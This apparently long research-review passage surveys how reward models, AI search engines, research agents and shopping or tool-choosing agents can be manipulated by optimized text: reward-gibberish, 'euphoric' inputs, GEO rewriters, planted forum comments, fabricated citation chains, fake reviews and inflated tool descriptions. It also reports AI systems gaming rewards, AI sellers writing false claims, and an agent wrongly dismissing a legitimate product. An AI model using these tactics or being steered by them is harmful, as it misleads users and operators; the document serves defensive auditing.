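An auditor can also do without a list of features and let an optimizer search for whatever scores highest, however strange the result.

In an early, accidental case, researchers at OpenAI trained a GPT language model too hard against a reward model that scored positive sentiment. The text then ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. The story usually got there by a plausible route, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case among 26 anecdotes about AI systems that found unexpected solutions. The reward model probably scored how cheerful the text was and not whether it fitted the prompt, so the same subject could score highest for every prompt.

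In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (April 2026), Zhang, Huo and colleagues looked for high-scoring text that, unlike the wedding stories, didn't have to be readable. They had a language model write responses, used a fixed table to swap each fragment of text for an unrelated one, and sent the resulting gibberish to a reward model. They then used the score as the reward for training the language model. Over many rounds, it learned to write responses that turned into high-scoring gibberish after the swap.

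The main target was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. GPT-5's answers to 100 test prompts scored 17.5 on average. The gibberish averaged 43.8, and all 800 samples outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. For a prompt requesting a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, a response full of repeated programming terms such as "BrowserAnimationModule" scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. Taken literally, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that, with the average lead of 26.3 points, people would choose the real answer about once in 260 billion comparisons. A second method of swapping fragments outscored GPT-5 in 97.6% of samples, and both methods also worked on a reward model built on Qwen, another language model.

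Random gibberish does not have this effect. It averaged −3.4 on the main target and never beat GPT-5. Before training, the swapped text beat GPT-5 only 1.1% of the time, so nearly all of its later wins came from the search.

The result also differs from Tinbergen's egg experiments, where a larger egg drew a stronger response. When Zhang and colleagues cut the second method's gibberish to various lengths, the first 1,792 tokens scored only about 7, while the full 2,048 scored above 30. An auditor who tested only shorter samples would have missed the problem.

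### Images and texts that models prefer

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, also from April 2026, describes a search for inputs, which the researchers call euphorics, that maximize a model's expressed preference. They presented it as a study of whether AI systems behave as though they have wellbeing, but it also tests how far someone can push a model's choices.

To measure preference, the researchers gave a model two conversation transcripts, formatted as if it had taken part in both, and asked which one had made it "more happy / less sad". They repeated this with many pairs, and also with images and audio, across 56 models. They then fitted two numbers to each item, one for how strongly the model prefers it and one for how much that preference varies (Williams, 2026, *Do bots feel bad?*). The first number is similar to a reward model's score, but it measures the model's own preference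 rather than the quality of a piece of work.

The researchers then optimized new inputs to win such comparisons. Ren, who worked on the study, said the optimization used only the model's choice between A and B (Gioino, 2026, *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*). The resulting euphorics were texts, images, and soft prompts, which are numbers fed into a model in place of words.

For the images, the search started from random noise and used the model's internals to decide how to change each pixel. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walk-through of the study, describes one search on Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, a model that reads both images and text. The preference score started near −2, passed that of the best natural image after about 75 steps, and settled around 4.5 by step 500. The final images still look like coloured static to people, though models describe kittens, pandas and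 smiling faces in them.

When a model ranked euphoric images alongside 644 short texts, it placed the images above 97% to 100% of the texts, including "cancer is cured". In another test, models chose among four unlabelled options for 100 rounds and saw an image after each choice. One option always led to a euphoric image, and three Qwen models picked it 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Models also complied with unsafe requests more often when the researchers offered euphoric images as a reward, though the increase was mostly below 5 percentage points. Scores on standard tests of ability did not fall noticeably, so the images were not simply confusing the models.

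People disagree about whether any of this involves pleasure. Williams argues that such experiments do not adequately separate pleasure and pain from preferences, value judgements or role-play. The philosopher Jeff Sebo told Gioino that the system may be playing a character, expressing what a helpful assistant would feel. An auditor can leave that question open, because under all of these interpretations the inputs changed what the models chose.

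The search optimized only the models' choices between A and B, but their ratings of their own happiness also rose, from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and their writing became more cheerful. The researchers take this as a sign that the measures share an underlying cause. If AI judges behave similarly, an input that distorts a judge's choice between two texts may also distort its marks out of ten, so asking the same judge for a mark is a poor check on its choice. A judge built on another model would be a better check, especially since the euphoric images had little or no effect on models other than the one they were made for.

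### What the extremes mean for outsiders

Most outsiders could not use these inputs. A kettle page full of programming terms would put off buyers, and a moderator would probably delete it. The image search required access to the target model's internals. The gibberish search required only scores, but one pass through Zhang and colleagues' 10,000 training prompts, with eight responses to each, takes 80,000 of them. A seller who tests thirty versions a month would need more than 200 years to collect that many.

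These obstacles are smaller in some settings. Anyone can download the reward models that Zhang and colleagues attacked and run the search privately, so hiding the scores does little to protect an operator who uses such a model unchanged. People also seldom read tool descriptions or product data published only for bots, so gibberish there might go unnoticed.

Requiring text to be readable does not rule out extreme preferences. One text euphoric made for Qwen 2.5 72B describes sunlight through leaves, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. The Center for AI Safety reports that models chose such texts over saving a human life in contrived comparisons. The blogger theposthumanist reports in *When Will Enough Be Enough?* that these homely scenes came from searches restricted to things that could really happen, and that unrestricted searches produced text that did not look human. A seller could paste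 a homely scene into a product page without alarming anyone, but it is much less certain that this would help, since the models were choosing what they preferred, not which product to recommend. An auditor can test this easily by inserting such a passage into a hundred product pages and counting any rise in score as a fault.

Extreme inputs are good evidence that a scorer can rank high on a public benchmark without being robust. Operators can also use them for adversarial training. But they are little help in finding which readable features the scorer over-rewards, because an input such as a string of programming terms may have nothing in common with a feature such as a confident tone.

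For most operators, it is therefore more useful to search under the limits an outsider faces. The auditor keeps the facts on a page the same, has an AI rewrite it fluently many times, and picks the highest-scoring version. Suppose the rewrites score the same as the original on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of 30 will then typically score about 1.0 above the original, which gives it a 73% chance of beating a rival equal to the original. The best of 500 will score about 1.5 above, for a chance of 82%. Hundreds of extra tries add fairly little when they don't make use of earlier scores. The gibberish search got much further because the attacking model learned from every score.

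The human judges should then compare the winning rewrites with the originals, since the highest-scoring version may also be the clearest. If they see no improvement, the auditor adds whatever the winners have in common to the list of candidate features and can build new pairs to test each feature separately.

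## Testing AI search answers against optimized web pages

A counterfactual pair shows how a scorer rates two texts it has already received, but a web page can fail before the language model reads it. The answer engine's crawler must find the page, the search system must retrieve it for the query, and a ranker must place it high enough for the model to read. The model may then use what the page says, link to it, or even recommend the product.

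### Where a page can win or lose

| Stage | The page succeeds if | What a tester can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled | The engine's crawler has fetched it | Visits in the website's own server logs |
| Retrieved | It comes back for at least one of the engine's searches | Search logs, which outsiders can't see in commercial products |
| Ranked | It lands high enough for the language model to read it | The same logs, or the ranker run on its own |
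| Used | The answer repeats something from the page | A planted detail that appears nowhere else |
| Cited | The answer also links to the page | The links in the answer |
| Recommended | The answer advises the reader to act on it | The verdict of a person or AI judge who reads the answer |

AI search answers often repeat a page's content or link to the page without doing both. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three cases: the answer repeats a page's content with a link, repeats it without a link, or links to the page without using its content.

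The choice of stage can also greatly change a headline figure. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, the study of 13-word insertions that Koebler reported, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) added short promotional texts to pages that research agents read. One agent, Co-STORM, retrieved the altered page in 60.6% of runs. It cited the page every time it retrieved it, and named the promoted product in 50.6% of those cases, or 30.7% of all runs. A summary of this result could truthfully give 100%, 61%, 51% or 31%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 38% to 51% across three agents as a citation rate, but the results show that this is how often a report named the product once the agent had retrieved the altered page.

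Zhang and colleagues searched each report for the product's name, so a report that warned readers against the product would count as a success for the attacker.

### From writing tips to trained rewriters

The term generative engine optimization (GEO) comes from a 2024 study by Aggarwal and colleagues. They had a language model rewrite web pages in one style at a time, for example by adding statistics, quotations or citations, and measured how much more prominent each page became in an AI search engine's answer. Guerra and colleagues report that adding citations raised the presence of pages ranked fifth by up to 115%.

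The same tactics had less effect in a later test. In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tried them on an engine built with Gemini that wrote each answer from five pages. They scored a page's visibility by how much of the answer cited it and how early those citations appeared. An untouched page scored 19.4, close to the 20 it would get if all five pages shared the answer equally. Adding citations raised the score to 21.5, and smoothing the prose, the best of the old tactics, raised it to 23.7. Stuffing the page with keywords lowered it to 18.1.

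Wu and colleagues built AutoGEO to derive tactics from the engine's behaviour instead of guessing. The system has the engine answer thousands of queries. For each query, it takes the two pages that differ most in visibility and asks a language model to explain the difference. Further prompts condense these explanations into short observations, merge tens of thousands of them into candidate rules, and discard the vague ones.

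The resulting rules sound like ordinary editorial advice: cover every main aspect of the topic, explain how and why, and give step-by-step instructions on shopping queries. A large language model can apply them directly. Wu and colleagues also trained a small model to do it at under 1% of the cost. The small model first learned to imitate a larger model's rewrites, then went through reinforcement learning with a reward in three parts:

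- how visible the rewritten page became in the engine's answer
- what share of the rules the rewrite followed
- whether it kept the original's main points without contradicting them.

On research questions, the large rewriter raised visibility from 20.2 to 43.8 and the small one to 38.5. The large rewriter raised visibility less on engines built with GPT and Claude, to 35.5 and 30.5 respectively. The five pages share one answer, so any visibility one page gains comes from the other four.

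Wu and colleagues call their method cooperative because the engine's answers mostly scored as well as before on automated measures, though on research questions the precision of the Claude engine's answers fell from 96.5% to 85.0%. But these measures assess only the answers, so they can't show whether a rewritten page deserved to double its share. The third part of the reward also allows new, unsupported claims, as long as they don't contradict the original page.

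### Training on an overview's own selections

In *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview*, Smirnov (2026) used rewards instead of rules to guide the rewriter. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, acted as the AI overview. It received seven to ten results for a shopping query, each with an address, a title and a snippet, and named the three most relevant. The rewriter could change only one result's snippet. It earned a reward if the overview then selected that result, and a smaller one for keeping the snippet short.

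The rewriter made no progress at first, when it saw only its own snippet, but began to improve once it could also read the competing snippets. Smirnov concludes that the overview's preferences are relative, so a snippet has to beat the others on the list rather than meet a fixed standard. When Smirnov removed the reward for brevity, the rewriter learned to make its snippet longer than all the others.

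Tinbergen had to guess at a cue, build a dummy and watch the birds. A rewriter trained to produce text the engine chooses repeats that cycle thousands of times, keeping whatever draws a stronger response and pushing further in the same direction. In effect, it mass-produces supernormal stimuli, and nobody needs to know which cue the engine is responding to. The ever-longer snippets are one example.

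The rewriting process also produced claims that nobody had checked. The overview had never selected one Walmart page for Starbucks gift cards. It did select a rewritten snippet that mentioned in-store pick-up, which had appeared in a competitor's snippet but not in Walmart's original. The claim may well be true of Walmart.

Smirnov then tested three ways of getting irrelevant or harmful content into the overview.

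- **In the target's snippet, before rewriting.** This failed. The rewriter leaned so heavily on the competing snippets that it dropped the planted text, and its training had not rewarded it for staying close to the original.
- **In the target's title.** This also failed. The rewriter polished the snippet but couldn't touch the title, and the overview, which took titles into account, left the result out.
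- **In a competitor's snippet.** This worked. The rewriter copied the planted content into its own snippet, and the overview cited the result.

The third attack mainly endangers the site that uses the rewriter, because anyone whose text appears in the same search results can get words onto that site's page. The two failures are not reassuring, since Smirnov used very few examples and expects all three attacks to work to some extent.

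Training also failed against one overview model, GPT-5 mini. It may have failed because that model seemed to rely more on web addresses than on snippets, though Smirnov also lists possible weaknesses in the training method. If the reliance on addresses is the reason, an outsider targeting such an engine would do better to get content onto a trusted site than to rewrite a snippet.

Smirnov's evidence that the overview was biased to begin with is weaker. On 48 of 90 queries, it selected the same snippet in all seven variations of the test, but that snippet may simply have been the right choice. In the gift-card example, it selected retailers' pages over Starbucks' own, which Smirnov reads as a bias towards third-party sources. But the Starbucks snippet was mostly the words "Carousel content" repeated, so there was little reason to select it.

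### CORE and GEO-Bench

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report much higher success rates in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*. They collected the top ten Amazon results for each of 200 products in 15 categories and asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 or Grok 3 to rank each list. The target was always the last product in the list. Their method, CORE, appends text to that product's description, checks the new ranking, and revises the text until the ranking is close to the desired one.

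Without added text, the last product never reached the top five. With the best type of text, it reached the top five in 91.4% of trials, the top three in 86.6% and first place in 80.3%.

The two most effective types were a step-by-step argument for the product and an imitation customer review. The review describes a purchase that nobody made, so the 91.4% reflects the effect of false evidence as well as presentation. Twenty annotators had trouble spotting the manipulation. They judged 18.4% of the samples with reviews to be manipulated, compared with 12.0% of untouched ones.

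Each such method usually comes with its own data, prompt and way of counting. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 methods, not including CORE, under a single protocol. It is unrelated to GEO-Bench, Aggarwal and colleagues' collection of test queries, which Wu and colleagues used. The newer benchmark has 729 targets in lists of seven to ten items. The ranker gets each list in ten random orders, before and after the edit, and the benchmark uses the target's median rank. An AI judge also checks each description for content meant to influence a ranking, using a threshold that wrongly flags 6% of the original descriptions.

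The table shows the results on the main ranker, Llama 3.1 8B, with rank gains converted to places in a list of ten.

| Method | What the outsider needs | Places gained | Moved to first place | Flagged by the judge | Places gained after removing flagged edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StealthRank, a computed string of words | The ranker's internal parameters | 0.3 | 10% | 100% | 0.0 |
| One attempt at a persuasive addition | Nothing | 0.5 | 7% | 15% | 0.4 |
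| Authoritative rewrite | Nothing | 0.7 | 9% | 10% | 0.7 |
| Rewrite with added quotations | Nothing | 0.9 | 15% | 76% | 0.2 |
| Rewrite combining all styles | Nothing | 1.1 | 22% | 31% | 1.0 |
| TAP, a search that learns from the ranker's responses | Repeated queries | 1.6 | 24% | 60% | 0.7 |

These effects are modest compared with CORE's. The authoritative rewrite comes closest to exploiting presentation alone. It gained less than one place, but the judge flagged it only slightly more often than untouched text. Adding quotations moved products further, though probably through false evidence unless the quotations had a source.

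Feedback from the ranker helped more than access to its internal parameters. TAP used the same attacking model as the single attempt but gained more than three times as much, with an average of 74 rankings per target. The methods that computed their text from the ranker's internal parameters did worst, probably because they optimized it for a different prompt from the one the benchmark used. An outsider who knew the real prompt might do much better with them.

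Nimase and colleagues also scored one set of StealthRank texts twice with the same ranker, first using StealthRank's own evaluation script and then using the shared protocol. The average gain fell from 0.25 to 0.05, on a scale where 1 means moving from last place to first. The scripts differed in prompt format, query wording and how they handled product order, but Nimase and colleagues did not determine which difference caused the drop.

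The results for another method, RAF, vary even more. Jin and colleagues report that it moved the last product to first place in 41% to 49% of their trials on household goods. Nimase and colleagues found that it moved 6% of targets to first place. The studies used different models, products and scoring, so both figures could be right, but an operator can't assume that either rate will hold elsewhere.

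### Whether search agents recommend what they find

CORE and GEO-Bench have a model rank a given list. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) instead let agents search, read and write an answer. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer recommended the attacker's product or service. They used 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. A proxy returned real, stored search results with one to three replaced by fabricated pages, which were never put on the live web.

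Across 13 models, success ranged from 0.0% of attacked cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8% for GPT-5.4 mini to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The average was 13.4%. Differences between types of attack were also large:

| What the fabricated results contained | Average success |
|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in the page's code | 0.3% |
| A snippet that made a claim missing from the page | 1.2% |
| False evidence hidden in the page's code | 2.4% |
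| One page that looked like an institution's | 14.2% |
| Three seemingly independent sources that agreed | 24.8% |
| An authority, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% |

Models' training against obeying hidden commands seems to work here, but it does little against fabricated pages that contain no commands.

The Apollo-9 wristband case left open what the number of articles contributed, and the rows on agreement bear on that question. On Gemini 3 Flash, one fabricated source succeeded 39% of the time, two succeeded 55% and three 77%. Repeating the same institutional page two or three times made almost no difference, and neither did the fabricated pages' position in the results. So the model appears to over-reward the number of *different* sources, as the insider in the wristband case believed. The comparison is imperfect because the repeated page was of a different type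 from the varied ones.

When the citation chain didn't win a recommendation, the answer still moved noticeably towards the attacker's claim in 15.0% of cases. Part of that is probably ordinary variation between runs. Answers shifted that far in only 2.5% to 2.7% of failed hidden-text attacks, which hardly ever worked and so give a rough estimate of that variation.

### One comment on a popular thread

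Chen and colleagues assumed that the fabricated pages would appear in the search results, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured whether a page would appear. In the Zhang study, the attacker adds a comment to a forum page that research agents already use, so they don't have to get a new page to rank.

The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all using GPT-4o mini. Sites where anyone can post, mainly Reddit, supplied 17% to 23% of the pages retrieved. The same few pages appeared repeatedly, and one YouTube video was retrieved for all 11 versions of a product question. For each topic, the researchers then took the page from these sites that was retrieved most often and used a proxy to add about 13 words promoting a fictitious product to its search snippet.

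The agents retrieved the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs, and their reports named the product in 38% to 51% of those runs. Overall, between about a fifth and two-fifths of all reports named the product, depending on the agent. When the text was added to a complete Reddit thread, where it made up at most 4% of the words, reports mentioned the product in 30% to 53% of the runs that retrieved the thread.

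Results also varied by subject. A fictitious roadside-assistance service appeared in 67% to 100% of reports once an agent had retrieved the page, while a fictitious cryptocurrency appeared in 0% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate test on supplements, whose sellers have targeted Reddit forums, using 460 questions adapted from such forums. Altering one page led Co-STORM to recommend a nonexistent compound about 10% of the time.

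In one respect, these figures probably overstate what an outsider would achieve, because Zhang and colleagues chose each target page from the agents' own search records for the same questions. A real attacker would have to guess from ordinary searches which pages the agent reads.

Commercial systems may also differ a great deal. Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from sites where anyone can post, but OpenAI Deep Research took only 0.4%, or three citations across 176 reports. Zhang and colleagues didn't attack either product, because that would have required putting false content on the live web.

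### Live pages in data voids

Guerra and colleagues constructed 56 data voids (topics with little or no existing web content) and filled each with a single page on the live web. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about these topics in a neutral, excited or skeptical tone. The page appeared in 31% of answers: 28.6% of all answers repeated its content with a link, 1.0% repeated the content without one, and 1.4% gave only a link.

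Success depended heavily on the site's standing. Guerra and colleagues used established websites, new ones they submitted to search engines by hand, and new ones they left for search engines to find. Excluding the last group raises the success rate to 42.3%. If the three groups were about equal in size, pages in that last group succeeded only about 8% of the time. The choice of assistant and the tone of the question had no large effect, so sounding doubtful gives a user little protection.

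The 31% includes answers that warned the reader. Assistants attached a warning to 26.8% of the content they repeated, so about 22% of all answers repeated it without one. Like the hot-dog contest, the test provides little evidence about which features an engine over-rewards, because the pages had almost no competition.

### From laboratory rates to the real web

Laboratory success rates usually assume that the model already has the page. If a method wins 80% of the time under that condition, but the page appears in only one search out of ten, it wins in 8% of searches overall. Jin and colleagues' product and Wu and colleagues' page were always on the list given to the model, but getting onto that list is the hard part for most new websites.

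Fixed lists also make tuning easier. CORE could revise its text against the same model and ten products until it produced the intended ranking. A real seller doesn't know what the shopper will type, or which rival products a search will return next week.

Rivals can optimize too. In one test by Jin and colleagues, three products competed, each with a different type of added text. On GPT-4o, the product with the weakest type ranked first in only 2.5% to 7.5% of trials. Without optimized competitors, the same type of text had moved last-placed household products to first place 33% of the time. Only one product can rank first, so no method can give every competing seller that uses it an 80% chance of the top spot.

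But attacks could also succeed more often in the field than in tests. An outsider can keep trying after a failure, while most tests report an average over single attempts. Chen and colleagues used at most three fabricated sources, while the Apollo-9 campaign used eleven articles. Zhang and colleagues put their text at the end of each thread, where an agent may never read it, but a real attacker could buy votes to move a comment up. And on an obscure query, a page would face far weaker competition on the real web than in a laboratory list with ten solid competitors.

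Success also depends so heavily on the model that old results are a poor guide to newer models. Chen and colleagues tested only recent models, and success rates still ranged from 0% to 31%. An operator should test the model it runs, with its own prompt.

### A minimal test

An operator can test most safely on a private copy of the search results, using a proxy to swap in altered pages, as Chen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues did. Before seeing any results, the operator picks 50 queries from its logs, including some queries with many good pages and some with few. For each query, it chooses one relevant page at random and prepares five versions with the same date and address.

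| Version | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Original | Baseline |
| Neutral rewrite by an AI editor | Shows what any rewrite by that editor would gain |
| Optimized rewrite with the facts unchanged | Measures presentation-only exploitation |
| Original plus one true and useful fact | Checks that honest improvement gets credit |
| Original plus one invented fact | Measures false evidence |

The third version's lead over the second is the gain to watch. People who know the subject should also compare those two versions without seeing the results, as with counterfactual pairs.

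Running each version ten times, with the order of results shuffled, produces 2,500 answers. The operator should do this once with the page forced into the results and once with the search system deciding whether to include it, and record every stage from retrieval to recommendation. A third round, in which two or three competing pages are optimized the same way, shows how much of the gain remains when competitors do the same. The same setup works for the article-count test proposed for the Apollo-9 case.

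An AI judge can read the answers, as long as it comes from a different model family and people check a sample. It should count warnings separately from recommendations, and also count refusals to recommend something legitimate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack in Chen and colleagues' main test, but in a side experiment with no attack, it wrongly dismissed a real software product in 8 of 10 cases.

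Repeated runs don't make up for a small number of queries. If an attack tends to work every time on some queries and never on others, 50 queries leave a success rate of 20% uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way, no matter how often the operator repeats them. Similarly, no attack on Claude succeeded in 264 cases, which would rule out a true rate much above 1% if every case were independent. But the cases came from only 44 questions, and if all cases from the same question would have the same outcome, the true rate could be as high as 7%.

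## Testing AI shopping and tool-choosing agents against sellers' text

When a user asks an AI agent to buy a stapler, the agent reads a list of offers and picks one. Shopping agents are easier to test than answer engines because the model sees every listing and makes a single choice. A tester who builds the page can change a listing's price, rating, position and wording independently. The share of trials in which the agent picks a product serves as the product's market share, which is what sellers care about. Because price is one of the features varied, the tester can express the effect of any other feature as an equivalent change in price.

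### A mock shop with eight products

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* Its page showed an agent eight products in two rows of four, based on real Amazon listings in categories from toothpaste to washing machines. The prompt asked for a good product for a typical person and stated no other requirements. For each category, they generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products' positions, varied prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly gave some products a "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" or low-stock tag.

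They then fitted a conditional logit model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula from two options to many. Each product j has a utility U_j, which adds up the contributions of its price, rating, position and so on, and

P(agent picks j) = e^(U_j) / (e^(U_1) + … + e^(U_8))

The model also shows how much each feature would let a seller raise the price without losing sales. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.224 to a product's utility, and each one-unit increase in the logarithm of price subtracted 1.623. A seller in the top row could therefore multiply the price by e^(1.224/1.623), or about 2.13, and sell as often as in the bottom row at the original price. The table lists the price change for each feature, and a negative figure means the seller would have to cut the price.

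| Feature | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| "Sponsored" tag | −8% | −14% | −11% |

The largest figures are rough. About two-thirds of the random price changes stayed within a factor of 1.35, so an increase of 113% is an extrapolation well beyond most of the data.

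All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the leftmost column, Claude the middle two, and Gemini the two on the right. If Claude picked a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it would pick the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row. The researchers assigned positions at random, so position was unrelated to quality. Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference to Claude or GPT-4.1 and only weakened the effect in Gemini. Position also had a strong effect when the agents read a plain text list instead of a screenshot.

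### One rewrite and one model update

Allouah and colleagues also tested what a seller could gain by rewording a product's title. They had GPT-4.1 act as a seller's agent for one randomly chosen product per category. They gave it the page, the product's features and every product's sales, and asked it to suggest a new title without inventing features. The researchers then ran the same 200 shuffled pages with the old title and with the new one.

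Rewriting a product's title once raised its share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the shopper, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The change was statistically significant in only a quarter of the combinations of category and shopping model, but some of those gains were large. For one mouse pad, the new title moved "PU Leather", "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" towards the front and added "Large", which the dimensions in the old title already implied. The mouse pad's share rose by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1, 5.3 with Claude and 2.0 with Gemini, though the Gemini gain could be chance.

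These gains are far smaller than CORE's, but CORE could revise its text repeatedly and write imitation reviews. The change to the mouse pad's title comes close to exploiting presentation alone, because the facts barely changed. But the new title may also have been clearer, and the researchers did not ask people to compare the two versions.

During the study, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The preview version had slightly favoured the bottom row, while its replacement clearly favoured the top. One fitness watch lost 25 percentage points of market share although its listing had not changed. A seller who had tuned a listing to the preview version would have had to start again, and an audit of that version would have described a model no longer in use.

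A model can also change without a new name. When Allouah and colleagues repeated their tests after about two months, Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row had grown significantly, while the other two models had barely changed. *BiasBusters* (2025), a study of how models choose between equivalent tools, used a web address that always served DeepSeek's latest model, and one of its later runs tested a different model after a silent update. An auditor should request a fixed version where the provider offers one, and repeat a small set of tests on a schedule even when no update has been announced.

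### The price that cancels a cue

The price equivalents from ACES depend on a fitted curve. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured price equivalents directly in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, but added a one-sentence cue to one description. They then raised that product's price until the model picked it only half the time. The price increase at that point is the cue's price equivalent.

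In one experiment, GPT-4o chose between two pairs of headphones, one of which was described as "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." The experiment used six product pairs and repeated each comparison 24 times at every price level, varying which product had the sentence and which came first. At equal prices, GPT-4o picked the product with the sentence in all 144 trials. The experiment then raised that product's price by 2%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 12%, 18% and 26%. GPT-4o picked it half the time at an estimated increase of 12.9%, or about $17 on headphones costing $129.99.

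That figure is an average over the six pairs. For the pair that actually cost $129.99, the price-equivalent was 10.0%, or $13. For another pair, GPT-4o still preferred the product with the sentence at a price difference of 26%. Rewording the question changed the figures for strong cues by up to 8 points, so the ranking of cues is more reliable than the exact percentages.

A simple count of choices at equal prices would have been misleading:

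| Sentence added | Picked at equal price | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A serial number is printed on the housing | 99% | 2.0% |
| Only a few are left in stock | 95% | 1.6% |
| Chosen by over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% |
| 9 out of 10 buyers keep it (rival: 1 out of 10 returns it) | 72% | 22.3% |

GPT-4o seems to have used almost any extra sentence to break a tie, but a useless sentence lost its effect once the product cost slightly more. The wording about keeping and returning won less often at equal prices, but made GPT-4o much less sensitive to price. The keeping and returning sentences are also the clearest case of two texts that differ only in presentation, because both state the same return rate. Llama 3.3 70B showed no preference between them.

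A high price-equivalent can mean that a cue is strong or that the model is barely sensitive to price. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing the product with the "10,000 customers" cue even when it cost more than twice as much. But when neither of two identical products had a cue, it still picked the one that cost 80% more in 44% of trials. Buecheler and colleagues therefore recommend always running a price test without a cue. In that test, GPT-4o picked the more expensive product only 1% of the time when the price difference was 10%.

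### Praise in tool descriptions

Sellers' wording also affects which tools, such as weather services and email senders, agents choose. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) studies choices among similar tools where no option is wrong, and cites earlier work in which editing a tool's description raised its use more than tenfold. Such results show how easily wording steers an agent, but measuring what the user loses requires a test in which at least one tool can't do the job.

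*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested both situations on two small models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini. Each trial gave the model a request and two tool listings. When both tools could do the job, adding four kinds of praise (such as "A world-class weather forecast tool") to one listing raised its selection rate by about 43 percentage points. A single superlative worked about as well as a checkable specification. When the listings were identical, the first one's selection rate was 72 points higher than the second's.

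Praise never led either model to pick a tool that didn't cover the required region or language. But when a tool's numerical limit was too small for the task, praise raised nano's rate of picking it from 16% to 51%. Nano did worst on a request involving a 300 MB file, picking a tool with a 5 MB limit in half the trials without praise and in 80% with it. The tools' limits were in different units (5 MB and 2 GB), which may have made them harder to compare.

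Wang's proposed remedy is for the registry, the public directory that lists the tools, to show limits as structured fields, hide sales text while an agent is choosing, and randomize the order. The results for nano on numeric limits show what the first two changes could contribute:

| What nano read | Picked the tool that could do the job |
|---|---|
| Prose, with praise on the weaker tool | 49% |
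| Structured fields, with praise on the weaker tool | 75% |
| Prose without praise | 84% |
| Structured fields without praise | 88% |

Removing praise from ordinary prose would have recovered most of the loss. Fields may still be more practical, since a registry can require a number more easily than it can remove every flattering phrase from a paragraph. Wang did not test a complete registry with all three changes, and decided to separate numeric limits from other limits only after seeing the data. The main results are provisional until independent raters confirm that the praise contains no factual claims.

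### Sellers that write their own claims

Someone also has to check the fields. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when AI agents write tool descriptions and nobody checks them. The researchers ran ten real data-collection tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram on every target, so they knew which questions each tool could answer. Each tool had an AI seller. In each round, the seller saw its rivals' descriptions and how often buyers had picked each tool, and could then rewrite its own description. The sellers' only instruction was to get picked more often. The buyers were two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which saw only the descriptions.

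All five models tested as sellers ended up claiming more data fields than the original descriptions did, including some that their tools usually failed to return. With four of the models, buyers still succeeded about as often as before. But Gemini 3.8 Flash sellers on Amazon ended up making an average of 4.7 claims per description that contradicted the sample output they had seen. They also copied their rivals' wording until the descriptions no longer distinguished the tools. Buyers relied on list position instead, and their success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, where random picks would have succeeded 28% of the time, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram.

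Buyers were right to prefer tools that return more data, but the claims they relied on were false. This differs from over-rewarding a tone, because the preference itself was sound. Even a better reader could not have recovered the missing information, since the descriptions no longer contained it. Real buyers would have some protection that the experiment removed. They could check a tool's reputation or try another tool after the first one failed, whereas Tang and colleagues ended each session at the first call.

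### Known brands and preferred sources

The effect of a brand name depends on what other information the agent has. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three models lists of ten skincare products with identical specifications, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. The models picked the real brand in all 670 trials, but small advantages could offset this preference. Chu and Hou estimate that, on average, an invented brand would win half the time with a rating 0.075 stars higher, a price 7.3% lower or 1.6 times as many reviews.

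These thresholds are approximate. Chu and Hou did not test any rating advantage between zero and 0.1 stars, so the 0.075 figure assumes a straight line between the results at those two points. The average also combines models with very different results. With a lead of 0.1 stars, the invented brand won 92% of trials on GPT-4o mini but only 22% on Claude Sonnet, where it stayed below 50% even with much larger rating leads.

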